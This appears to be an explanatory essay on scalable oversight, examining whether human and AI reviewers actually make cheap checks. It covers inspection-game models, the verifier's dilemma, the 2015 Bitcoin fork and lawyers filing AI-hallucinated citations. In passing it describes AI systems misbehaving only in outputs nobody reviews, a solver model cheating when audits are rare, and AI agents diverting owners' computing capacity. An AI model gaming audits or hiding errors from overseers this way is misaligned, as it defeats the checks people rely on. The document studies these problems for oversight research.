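# Will Cheap Checks Be Made? Reviewer Behaviour and the Oversight of AI

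## The assumption that cheap checks will be made

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that seeks methods for weaker overseers, human or machine, to supervise AI systems whose work they could not produce themselves. Use of the term has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of aligning a model during training with only limited human oversight, and that Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

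Checking an answer often takes far less work than producing it, and most of these methods depend on that difference. They also depend on somebody doing the checking, since an easy check is no use if nobody makes it. Researchers have argued for years about whether checking is easier, but they have paid much less attention to whether the people and AI systems assigned to check will do so.

### Producing an answer and checking one

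The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a correct output and checking one. Sudoku is the usual example. A person solving a hard puzzle has to try numbers, run into contradictions and back up, but can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Basu and Sabin (2026) write in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that this check takes seconds.

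Computer science has a more exact version of this idea. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow imagines an employee of Meta whose boss wants a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do at once. But a billion users form more than 10^2,000 different groups of 300, and nobody knows a way to find a group of mutual friends that is significantly faster than trying them all. The problem belongs to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are much harder to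 solve than to check. Nobody has proved this, and Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

Language models also show a gap between checking and producing, though for other reasons. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes the computational gap from an aesthetic one (recognising good prose without being able to write it) and a factual one (answering "Is Paris the capital of France?" more reliably than "What is the capital of France?"). The researchers trained open models from four families on invented facts, and the models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers then changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both it and the outdated one as correct.

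*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on hard mathematics, with human annotators' judgments as the standard. It compared how often each model wrote a correct step in a solution with how often it correctly graded its own steps. The grading score was higher for every model, with exceptions on only a few problems. A model that approved every step without reading it would get the same score for grading as for solving, so only the amount by which the grading score is higher is evidence of checking.

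### How oversight methods use the gap

The simplest use is human feedback. Reviewers compare a model's answers instead of writing better ones, and developers train the model towards the answers reviewers prefer. This works as long as people can judge the answers. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) expects it to start failing once AI systems take on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate.

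AI-written critiques are meant to raise that limit. A person will struggle to find the subtle bugs in a large body of code written by a model. If a second model identifies a line and an input that makes it fail, the person only has to confirm the bug, which is much easier.

In debate, two AI systems argue over whether an output is correct and a human judges the outcome. The debaters keep narrowing a large question until they reach a disagreement small enough for the judge to settle. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debate as one of the primary approaches in the field. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the founding theoretical result that a limited judge can certify answers to every problem in PSPACE if the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial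 amount of memory, and it includes all of NP.

*Oversight*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, says that none of these techniques is viable unless "verification is easier than generation". It adds that verification can still be difficult, since checking a long proof is tiring and prone to mistakes.

### The dispute over whether checking is easier

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the main defence of the claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. His best example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and reviewing it takes about 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet when separate committees judged the same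 papers, they agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions, and on 94% for the papers rated highly enough for a talk or spotlight.

The 77% is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also does not show that the decisions were correct, since two committees can share a blind spot. Still, there is clearly some signal for about a hundredth of the effort.

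John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, denies that checking is in general easier than producing. He regards the appeal to NP as close to circular, because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. He offers halting programs as a case where checking is harder. Anybody can write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

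*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) helps to explain when checking an answer is harder than producing one. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a candidate by comparing the two, so checking is no harder than producing. As the number of right answers grows, producing gets easier because any of them will do, but the checker must still tell right answers from near misses. Programs that halt are an extreme case. Writing one is easy, because there are infinitely many and some are a single line long, but no general method can determine whether any given program halts.

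Paul Christiano, who helped invent both human-feedback training and debate, thinks such cases matter little for delegation. Suppose a customer wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is hard to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but a twelve-inch pile is easy to make, so the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a reviewer who cannot tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for one that obviously does.

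Wentworth answers that borderline cases stop being harmless when an adversarial producer searches for them. Christiano replies that the overseer has help as well. Finding a security hole may be very hard, but confirming one that somebody else has found is usually easy. He points to a contest for innocent-looking C programs that hide malicious behaviour, where laypeople can recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone shows it to them. Wentworth considers this weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice the flaws they could not verify.

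Christiano had raised a related worry in the online discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier essay by Leike. Developers who select research because it looks good to a reviewer also select research that fools the reviewer. Christiano thought it very unclear how large that problem would be for alignment research. Leike himself doubts the strongest version of his claim, that unaided people would never accept a bad alignment proposal. He also lists exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is a genuine signature, and reviewing code that may contain a trojan, without being allowed to run it, could be harder than rewriting it from scratch. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, argues in *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

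Most of the remaining disagreement is about adversaries and whether a single missed flaw would be fatal, neither of which matters much for a great deal of ordinary review. Nobody on either side thinks it is hard to find out whether a cited court case exists or whether a column of figures adds up. We can therefore accept Christiano and Leike's claim for tasks of this kind. The check is cheap, in that it takes far less work than producing the output did and the reviewer is able to carry it out.

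### Can be checked, is checked, and the check works

Even if a check is quick, it doesn't follow that a reviewer will make it or that it will work. Suppose a newspaper editor receives a completed sudoku grid to print as tomorrow's solution. She can check it in under a minute, but if the last thousand grids were right, she may well not. If she does check, she may miss a repeated 7, or spot it and print the grid anyway because the page is due.

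Theoretical work on debate mostly concerns whether an output can be checked. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) observes that this research has largely focused on what an overseer with limited computing resources can verify, and much less on how people verify, though the framing of even truthful evidence can sway them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the verifier in the formal proofs is an efficient algorithm that consults a human for only a few judgments. The algorithm runs whenever the protocol calls it, but a person may skip a check because they are tired, are paid by the item, or are sure that a colleague has already looked.

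The chance that review stops an error is a product:

catch rate = check rate × detection rate × share of detected errors acted on

The check rate is the share of outputs on which the reviewer makes the assigned check. The detection rate is the share of errors in checked outputs that the reviewer notices. The catch rate is the share of all errors that review stops. Suppose reviewers make half of their assigned checks, notice 80% of the errors in what they check, and act on 90% of the errors they notice. The catch rate is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Out of 100 errors, 50 are in outputs that nobody checks. Reviewers miss another 10 when they check, notice 4 but don't act on them, and stop the remaining 36.

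A perfect detection rate would raise the figure only to 0.45, while making every check would raise it to 0.72. An organisation in this position that spent its money on training reviewers to detect more would be working on the wrong factor, and it could not know that unless it had measured the check rate.

The formula assumes that errors are as common in checked work as in unchecked work. Reviewers will do better than the formula predicts if they are good at picking out suspicious outputs to check, and worse if an AI system can predict which outputs will go unread and misbehaves only in those.

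Published results often don't separate these factors. Leike reports that AI-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in a task that was not hard for them, and gives one possible explanation, that "our human labelers aren't actually that careful". If that is right, part of the gain may have come from getting people to look properly at all. A count of flaws found cannot separate this effect from helping careful people notice more.

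### The case for sampling

The strongest defence of the assumption is that training does not require a person to read every output. Developers employ the reviewers, so they can pay, test and replace them. They can also have reviewers check only a sample of outputs, then train on the results. Leike puts the feedback behind InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, at about 50,000 comparisons for roughly 300,000 training episodes, few enough episodes that people could have labelled them all by hand. Some debate protocols reduce the human share further, to a handful of judgments per question.

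The defence is stronger where flaws are common. If a flaw appears in a fraction f of outputs, and reviewers check n outputs at random with detection rate d, the chance of noticing the flaw at least once is 1 − (1 − fd)^n. For a flaw in 1% of outputs, a detection rate of 0.8 and a sample of 500, that is about 98%. If the reviewers skip a random half of the sample and approve it unread, the chance is still about 87%. So a developer who only wants to learn that a common flaw exists can tolerate a lot of skipping.

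The same 500 checks find a rare flaw, one that appears in 1 output in 10,000, only about 4% of the time, even if reviewers skip none of them. Skipping also does more damage when the labels are used to train the model. A reviewer who skips a check usually still records an approval, which looks the same in the data as an approval from someone who read the work, so training rewards output the reviewer did not read.

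The defence is weakest after training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the overseer at deployment is often one person deciding whether to accept a single answer from a model. A sample of other answers does not help that person, and no developer is paying them to check. AI systems that do research produce code and experiments in bulk, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to match. It also reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so most of the evidence on whether reviewers check has to come from other kinds of review.

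The assumption would be supported by evidence that people in ordinary workplaces make nearly 100% of checks that take little effort, even when nobody is watching. It would also be supported by evidence that reviewers who do not know they are being tested still catch a high share of errors when errors are rare and time is short. For the sampling defence in particular, the evidence would have to show that paid reviewers read what they are paid to read, or that random spot checks make them do so.

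Low check rates for checks that take minutes would be evidence against the assumption, especially where a missed error has serious consequences for the reviewer. A catch rate that rises sharply when only the reviewers' incentives change would also be evidence against it, because it would mean the reviewers already had the skill and were not using it. A single missed error is weak evidence either way, since the same mistake remains whether the reviewer skipped the check or did it badly. To distinguish the two, a study needs a record of the check itself, such as a log of which files the reviewer opened and for how long.

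## Models of when a reviewer gains by skipping a check

A five-minute check may be short compared with the work it covers, but the reviewer still has to give up the five minutes. Economists and computer scientists have modelled when a reviewer gains by doing so. Their models cannot be used to estimate how often real reviewers skip checks, because the modellers choose the payoffs. But the models do show that a competent, well-rested and unbiased reviewer can have good reason to skip a check.

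### One reviewer deciding alone

Suppose an output contains an error with probability p, the check finds an error with probability d, and an error that gets through costs the reviewer L. On average the check saves the reviewer p × d × L. If it costs c, a reviewer who weighs nothing else will make it only when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and an error that gets through takes the reviewer 2,400 minutes (a 40-hour week) to repair and explain. The reviewer then checks only if the error rate is above 5 / (0.8 × 2,400), or about 0.26%, which is one output in 384.

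If the generator's error rate is just above 0.26%, the reviewer checks every output, and about 0.052% of outputs contain an uncaught error. If the developers then improve the generator slightly, so that its error rate falls just below 0.26%, the reviewer stops checking and every error gets through. Five times as many errors now go uncaught, and the developers would have to cut the generator's error rate by another 80% to bring uncaught errors back down to 0.052% of outputs.

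At the threshold, the reviewer loses nothing by skipping the check, because the check takes exactly as much time as it saves them. The employer can lose a great deal. If the employer loses 100 times as much time to an error as the reviewer does, then skipping the check saves the reviewer 5 minutes per output and loses the employer an average of 500 minutes.

L also depends on whether anybody finds out who approved the work. If the employer traces only one error in ten back to the reviewer, the average loss falls to 240 minutes and the threshold rises to 2.6%. The reviewer would then skip checks on a generator that gets 2.5% of its outputs wrong.

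The sudden jump depends on assuming that all reviewers have the same threshold. If their thresholds are spread evenly between error rates of 0.1% and 0.4%, checking declines gradually, but the perverse effect remains. As the generator's error rate falls from 0.4% to 0.24%, uncaught errors rise from 0.08% of outputs to about 0.15%. They then fall, but are still above 0.08% when the error rate reaches 0.1% and the last reviewer stops checking.

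The model also assumes that reviewers know the error rate, but they can learn it only slowly. A reviewer who makes this check on 300 outputs has a 79% chance of finding no errors if the true rate is 0.1%, and a 38% chance if it is 0.4%. So finding no errors is weak evidence of which side of the threshold the generator is on. A reviewer who stops checking can learn about the rate only from errors that come to light in other ways.

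### Deciding what to delegate and how hard to check

In many jobs, the person who checks an AI system's work also chose to delegate it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses the probability of delegating a task to the AI and the effort s to spend on verifying the result. The worker finds more errors with more effort, but with diminishing returns. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand.

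The gain from checking is what the paper calls the verification surplus function:

Φ(s) = (1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

p_a is the AI's chance of getting the task right, so 1 − p_a is its error rate, and φ(s) is the chance of finding an error with effort s. The square bracket is the value to the worker of finding an error. Redoing the task costs C_w and succeeds with probability p_w, and a success brings the benefit b and avoids the loss ℓ. C_v(s) is the cost of checking. This is the same comparison the single reviewer makes (error rate × detection × value, less the cost), except that the worker can also choose how thorough to be.

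A worker who maximises their own payoff does one of three things: works by hand, delegates without checking, or delegates and checks. For any given level of effort, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks they delegate, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny change in the worker's skill can therefore move them from doing every task by hand to delegating every task unchecked. The change from checked to unchecked delegation is gradual, because the worker can always check a little less until effort reaches zero. The single-reviewer example had a sudden drop because its check took either five minutes or no time at all.

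In the paper's illustrative example, a worker can gain by delegating to the AI without checking while the institution loses. Getting a task right instead of wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also bears 30% of the worker's costs. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so unchecked delegation loses the worker 1.4 units in worse results (10% of 14). Anyone for whom doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort will therefore delegate it. A worker for whom it takes 1.5 units, and who checks too poorly to gain from checking, gains 0.1 units by delegating. The institution loses 2.6 units in worse results and recovers only 0.45 from the saved effort (30% of 1.5).

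A better AI system can make this worse. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, workers start delegating when doing the task by hand takes 0.7 units of effort, rather than 1.4. A poor checker who needs 1 unit of effort therefore switches from manual work to delegation, gaining 0.3 units while the institution loses 1. Huang and colleagues find a similar effect for checking skill. A worker who becomes a somewhat better checker may start delegating before their checks are good enough for the institution to benefit.

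Both losses depend on the assumed payoffs. If the worker and the institution had the same stakes, the worker would never choose something that hurt the institution. The losses also require the AI to be less accurate than the worker. If the AI is at least as accurate, unchecked delegation cannot leave the institution worse off than without AI, though the institution may still do worse than if the worker checked. The abrupt switch also depends on the payoffs. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises steeply with the amount delegated, workers delegate part of their work and the switch becomes gradual.

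In this example, a thorough check costs the worker 1 unit, two-thirds as much as doing the task, so it is not a cheap check. At that cost, only workers who could find at least 24% of the AI's errors at full effort check at all. If the check cost a tenth as much, that threshold would fall to 3%, and nearly everybody would check. But if the AI also made errors on only 1% of tasks instead of 35%, the threshold would rise to about 53%, and workers below it would skip even the cheap check.

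Huang and colleagues show how an institution could fit the model to data by applying it to one clinician who read 38 cases both with and without AI help. The clinician got 44.7% of cases fully right alone. With AI help, the clinician got 39.5% and took about a third less time. The AI alone got 36.8%. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician's checks caught 9.3% of the AI's errors. That estimate rests on a single case, because the clinician got 15 cases right with AI help and the AI alone got 14. The exercise should be treated only as an illustration, which is how the paper presents it.

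### When the producer responds to the auditor

The models so far assume a fixed error rate, but an AI system in training may learn to make more errors where nobody checks. An inspection game describes this situation. One side chooses whether to break a rule, and the other chooses whether to spend resources on an inspection.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the game to two language models. A solver answers questions and can gain by giving a persuasive wrong answer. An auditor decides whether to send the answer for a fuller examination, which takes extra resources. An incentive here means only that training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, so neither model has to think about its rewards.

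No settled pattern of pure behaviour is possible in this game. If the solver is always honest, auditing is a waste and the auditor stops. If the auditor has stopped, the solver does better by cheating. Once the solver cheats, auditing pays again, and once the auditor audits, honesty pays again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side acts at random with a probability that leaves the other side indifferent:

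honest share = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

audit rate = solver's gain from cheating / penalty if caught

The penalty here is the difference between the solver's reward for an answer that passes an audit and its reward for one that fails. In the model's formulas, the solver's honesty depends on the auditor's payoffs rather than its own, and the audit rate depends on the solver's payoffs rather than the auditor's.

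Suppose the solver gains 1 unit whenever it cheats and loses 4 each time it is caught. The auditor gains 19 for each catch, loses 1 for each audit, and loses another 1 for each false alarm. In equilibrium, the auditor audits 25% of answers and the solver cheats on 10%. The table shows this equilibrium and how it shifts under two changes to the payoffs.

| Payoffs | Audit rate | Violation rate | Answers with an unaudited violation |
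|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 25% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Penalty doubled, from 4 to 8 | 12.5% | 10% | 8.75% |
| Reward for a catch raised from 19 to 39 | 25% | 5% | 3.75% |

Doubling the penalty halves the auditing but leaves the violation rate unchanged, so slightly more violations go uncaught. Agarwal and colleagues credit this "paradox of penalties" to two papers from 1989 and 1990 by the political scientist George Tsebelis. Paying the auditor more for catching violations does reduce them, but in equilibrium it does not increase auditing.

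The paradox holds only under certain assumptions. The penalty must already be larger than the gain from cheating, or no amount of auditing would deter the solver. Both sides must also play the equilibrium strategies, but people in laboratory versions of the game respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Most importantly, the auditor must be free to decide case by case. If an organisation could commit to auditing a random 26% of answers, the solver would never gain by cheating at the original penalty. If the penalty were doubled, the organisation could audit only 13% with no loss of honesty.

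Agarwal and colleagues suggest a protocol of this kind, in which a judge examines every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The auditor could then no longer hide errors by never flagging anything. The protocol would still need penalties large enough to deter the solver and a judge who can tell good answers from bad.

They also trained real models, using copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open coding model, as both solver and auditor. The solver could either write a Python program or abstain, and the auditor could either write one test meant to expose a bug or abstain. Because learning systems may circle around a mixed equilibrium without settling there, the researchers used a controller that kept switching among eight sets of rewards, based on which had been working best.

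Over the run, the share of samples in which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6% on held-out problems. It stayed near 60% in two runs with fixed rewards, and at 62.2% when the researchers trained the solver alone. Much of the drop came from the solver learning to abstain, mostly on problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer those problems, 86% of its answers failed, against 58% across all problems. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, the solver also submitted less wrong code than the model trained with simple fixed rewards, but it solved fewer problems. Each result comes from a single training run, so we do not know how much the results would vary between runs.

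One of the fixed-reward runs bears more directly on skipped checks. Partway through training, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor too little incentive to keep inspecting. But errors were still common in that run, with the solver submitting wrong code in about 60% of held-out samples at the end.

The rewards may provide a simpler explanation. The auditor earned 1 point for catching a bug and lost nothing for staying silent about wrong code, but it lost 0.15 points for a test that missed the bug, 1 for a false alarm and 2 for malformed output. An auditor that seldom writes a good test therefore does best by staying silent. If that is what happened, the single reviewer's threshold with a low detection rate explains the run without the inspection game.

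### When several reviewers share a check

Adding reviewers gives each of them a new reason to skip a check, because somebody else may already have looked. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma in a paper on cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin keeps its ledger as a chain of blocks, each a batch of transactions. Participants called miners compete to add the next block and earn bitcoin when they succeed. A miner should check the latest block before building on it, but is rewarded only for adding blocks. Every miner benefits if somebody checks, but each can save time by leaving the checking to others. Ethereum did not reward checking either when it ran on mining, as Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*.

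Suppose, as in the single-reviewer example, that one output in 100 has an error, a 5-minute check always finds it, and every reviewer loses 2,400 minutes if it gets through. A lone reviewer checks everything, because each check saves 24 minutes on average. With two reviewers who behave alike and cannot coordinate, each skips 21% of the checks in equilibrium, and 4% of outputs go unchecked. With ten, each skips 84% and 17% of outputs go unchecked, so the group lets more errors through than the lone reviewer despite having ten times the capacity.

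This result also depends on the ten reviewers being unable to coordinate. If they can agree that one of them always checks, none has a reason to deviate, and no error gets through. The calculation also assumes that each reviewer bears the full loss from an error. If they split a fixed loss, each would have even less reason to check.

A real case occurred on the Bitcoin network in July 2015. A stricter rule for valid blocks took effect once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks carried a signal of support for it. Soon afterwards, early on 4 July, a small miner who had not upgraded produced a block that broke the rule. Other miners should have rejected it. But according to the Bitcoin.org alert quoted by CryptoCoinsNews (2015), "roughly half the network hash rate" (miners' computing power) was mining without fully validating blocks, and those miners built on the invalid one. The invalid chain grew to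 six blocks in about 100 minutes, and a second invalid chain appeared the next day. Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* also attributes the problem to miners who did not properly validate blocks before building on them.

Skipping the check saved only a few seconds to tens of seconds per block, according to Todd (2015), a Bitcoin developer writing on the project's mailing list that day. Margins were thin enough for this to matter, and miners had written custom software to skip the check. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so a miner who waits ten seconds to validate each one loses nearly 2% of their mining time. Even if building on an invalid block wastes 100 minutes of work, skipping a ten-second check saves time overall as long as fewer than one block in 600 is invalid.

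A week later, Wilcox (2015) argued more generally in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue* that any cost of verifying gives miners a reason not to verify, though the risk of building on a bad block discourages them from skipping the check. Garzik (2015) replied that the miners with invalid blocks had been punished by losing the income from them. That is true, so the miners skipped the check even though they would bear the loss from a missed error. But the loss came only after miners with half the network's computing power had been skipping the check for some time.

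The fork is better evidence than the models because it gives a rough check rate, and we know how much work the check takes. It also shows that a promise to check can be unreliable. If 95% of blocks signalled support for the new rule while half the computing power was not validating, then a large share of miners had signalled support for a rule they were not checking. However, the estimate measures computing power, and a few large operations may account for most of it. We also can't tell from the fork how many of these miners were relying on others to check and how many thought invalid blocks were too rare to worry about.

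Luu and colleagues proposed changing the incentives to reward correct verification, and *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) describes one way to do this. Miners could challenge a block they believe contains a wrong transaction, earning a reward if they are right and paying a penalty if they are wrong. If errors are very rare, verifiers earn few rewards, so some later designs insert deliberate errors for them to find.

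### When others can see the skipping

A reviewer who sees colleagues accept AI output unchecked may start doing the same. Two models from 2026 describe different reasons why this could spread through a group.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that people skip checks because of competition. Each person uses AI either responsibly, verifying when needed, or "delegatively", aiming for as much output as possible. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma. Everybody does better if all verify than if nobody does, but each person does best by skipping while the others verify, and worst by verifying while the others skip. People who would prefer to check see faster colleagues getting ahead and stop checking, and Hila calls the resulting state "delegation lock-in". Hila also describes a mixed outcome, in which a stubborn minority keeps checking, and one in which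 institutions impose rules and audits that change the payoffs.

The conclusion follows from the assumed order of payoffs, but Hila offers no data to support that order. If reviewers who skipped a check soon suffered the consequences of their errors, skipping would no longer be the best response to colleagues who verify, and there would be no dilemma. The assumed order is most plausible where speed is easy to see and mistakes are discovered late or mainly hurt someone else.

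In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026), skipping a check is more appealing when others skip it too. The model simulates 400 people who, on each of a long series of tasks, work alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify it. They update their trust in the AI as they go. Verifying reveals how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gives a weaker signal, biased in the AI's favour. Unchecked use becomes more attractive to each person in proportion to the share of their contacts who accepted answers unchecked in the previous round.

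With a weak AI and hard tasks, people in the simulation verify 29% of the time when this social effect is absent and 0.2% of the time when it is at its strongest setting. When connected people share only their experience of how well the AI performed, their levels of trust converge, but on average they rely on the AI about as much as before, so connection alone does not cause the drop.

The decline is gradual in the full simulation, even at settings where a simplified version of the equations allows sudden tipping, in which a group drops from one stable state to another. Biswas attributes this partly to differences between people, much as varied thresholds turn a single reviewer's sudden drop into a gradual one. A slow decline would be harder for an organisation to notice.

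Biswas tests three remedies in a model where people initially verify only 4% of the time. Reducing the effort of verification by three-quarters raises the rate to 12%, weakening the social effect raises it to 17%, and making other people's checks visible raises it to 100%.

That comparison depends heavily on the model's settings, however. Biswas made the influence of visible checking more than three times as strong as that of visible skipping, and reports only partial recovery with weaker settings. Nothing in the model comes from measured behaviour, so the ranking of the remedies is a hypothesis to test by experiment.

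A remedy that works in one workplace may also have side effects when everyone adopts it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert computing capacity from the work their owners want, and owners can pay for verification to discourage this. When all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit. Spending more on verification therefore does not necessarily leave people better off, although moving a little money into it from AI capacity can. These results, too, depend on assumed payoffs, such as an AI agent valuing both its firm's profits and its own score.

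## Case reports from courts, auditing, banking and insurance

Courts, regulators and journalists have documented many cases of real reviewers skipping a check. Unlike the models, these reports often show how much time or money the check would have taken and what the reviewer gained by skipping it. The largest recent group of cases comes from court filings that lawyers and others wrote with AI.

### Looking up a court case

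Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and each citation tells the reader where to find the decision. Language models sometimes produce hallucinated citations, which refer to cases that do not exist. Looking up the citation in a database exposes most of these. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup tool run by Free Law Project, an American nonprofit. The tool handles one citation at a time, and a version for software developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the group's database. If each lookup takes a minute, checking a brief's 20 citations one at a time takes 20 minutes, far less than writing the brief.

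A lookup shows only that a case exists, so somebody still has to read the case to learn whether it supports the argument. The person doing the lookup also needs to take some care, because an invented case can carry a real case's citation. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation.

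The first well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a federal court in Manhattan. One of the passenger's lawyers did the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague who relied on him signed the brief in March 2023 without reading any of the cases it cited. Several of those cases did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court. The lawyer who did the research later testified that he had not thought ChatGPT could make up cases. In the single-reviewer model, he put the error rate at zero, so no check was worth making.

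Avianca's lawyers then told the court that they could not find the cases. The passenger's lawyers now had a specific reason to check the citations, but they kept defending them. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that this was bad faith, and in June 2023 he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the fullest list of such cases. The list covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He started it in April 2025 and finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

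*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the researcher had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. His counts for 2026 are 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, although he may still find more decisions from those weeks. The counts also lag behind lawyers' behaviour, because courts often take months to rule on a bad filing.

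Most of the people responsible had no lawyer. Hicks puts the number of cases involving licensed lawyers at more than 800, out of over 2,000 worldwide. UNC Law Library attributes about 60% of the 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June 2026 to people representing themselves and 40% to lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64 of 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers or their firms. The rest are mixed or unclear, and the list includes suspected and disputed cases.

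Lawyers provide better evidence than people representing themselves of whether people make the checks assigned to them. People representing themselves may not know that a chatbot can invent cases, or where to check that a case exists. Lawyers learn to look up cases as students, and American court rules require them to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a filing.

Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices responsible for the filings, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Most law firms are small, and Pfefferkorn had no count of the filings that each kind of firm makes, so these figures do not show that small firms check less.

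### How lawyers missed the errors in 2026

In a lawsuit against Nevada brothels, the plaintiff had a local lawyer and six attorneys from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. The local lawyer used AI on a motion and filed it with hallucinated citations. Masnick (2026), on the news site Techdirt, quotes Judge Andrew Gordon's account of what followed. Both the local lawyer and one of the group's attorneys said the group was supposed to double-check his citations. The group's attorneys had not read the other side's response, which listed the errors at length, even though the local lawyer had asked them to review the reply to it.

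The other side then pointed out misquotations in the reply too. About a month later, the plaintiff's lawyers filed an amended motion meant to correct the errors. It still cited one nonexistent case and another that does not address the point in question.

A month is enough time to look up two cases, so time pressure cannot easily explain the second failure. The two citations supported a central argument of the motion, and the plaintiff's new local lawyer later conceded that he could find no existing Nevada law supporting it. An honest check would therefore have taken a few minutes of work and also meant giving up the argument. Judge Gordon ordered the group and the first local lawyer's firm to pay the other side's legal fees for the episode.

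Other failures arose from how lawyers divide work. Many American courts require lawyers from elsewhere to work with a locally admitted lawyer, who may sign a brief someone else wrote. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a federal case in Delaware in which the local lawyer said he had received the filing at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the two who were not local counsel.

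Adding signatures to a document does not ensure that anyone checks it. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five attorneys for one company had broken the rules by signing filings with fabricated or misrepresented authorities. Nobody had checked the citations. The verifier's dilemma would explain this if each attorney relied on the others to check, but the result would have been the same if each had thought errors unlikely.

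Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to find errors, but they do not report them all. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where a motion misquoted an authority, misstated what it stood for or relied on one from the wrong jurisdiction. The judge waited to see what the opposing lawyers would do, and they flagged one nonexistent quotation. They may have noticed more and thought one was enough, but a court that relied on them would have learned of only one of the eight problems. The judge ordered one of the motion's two lawyers to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

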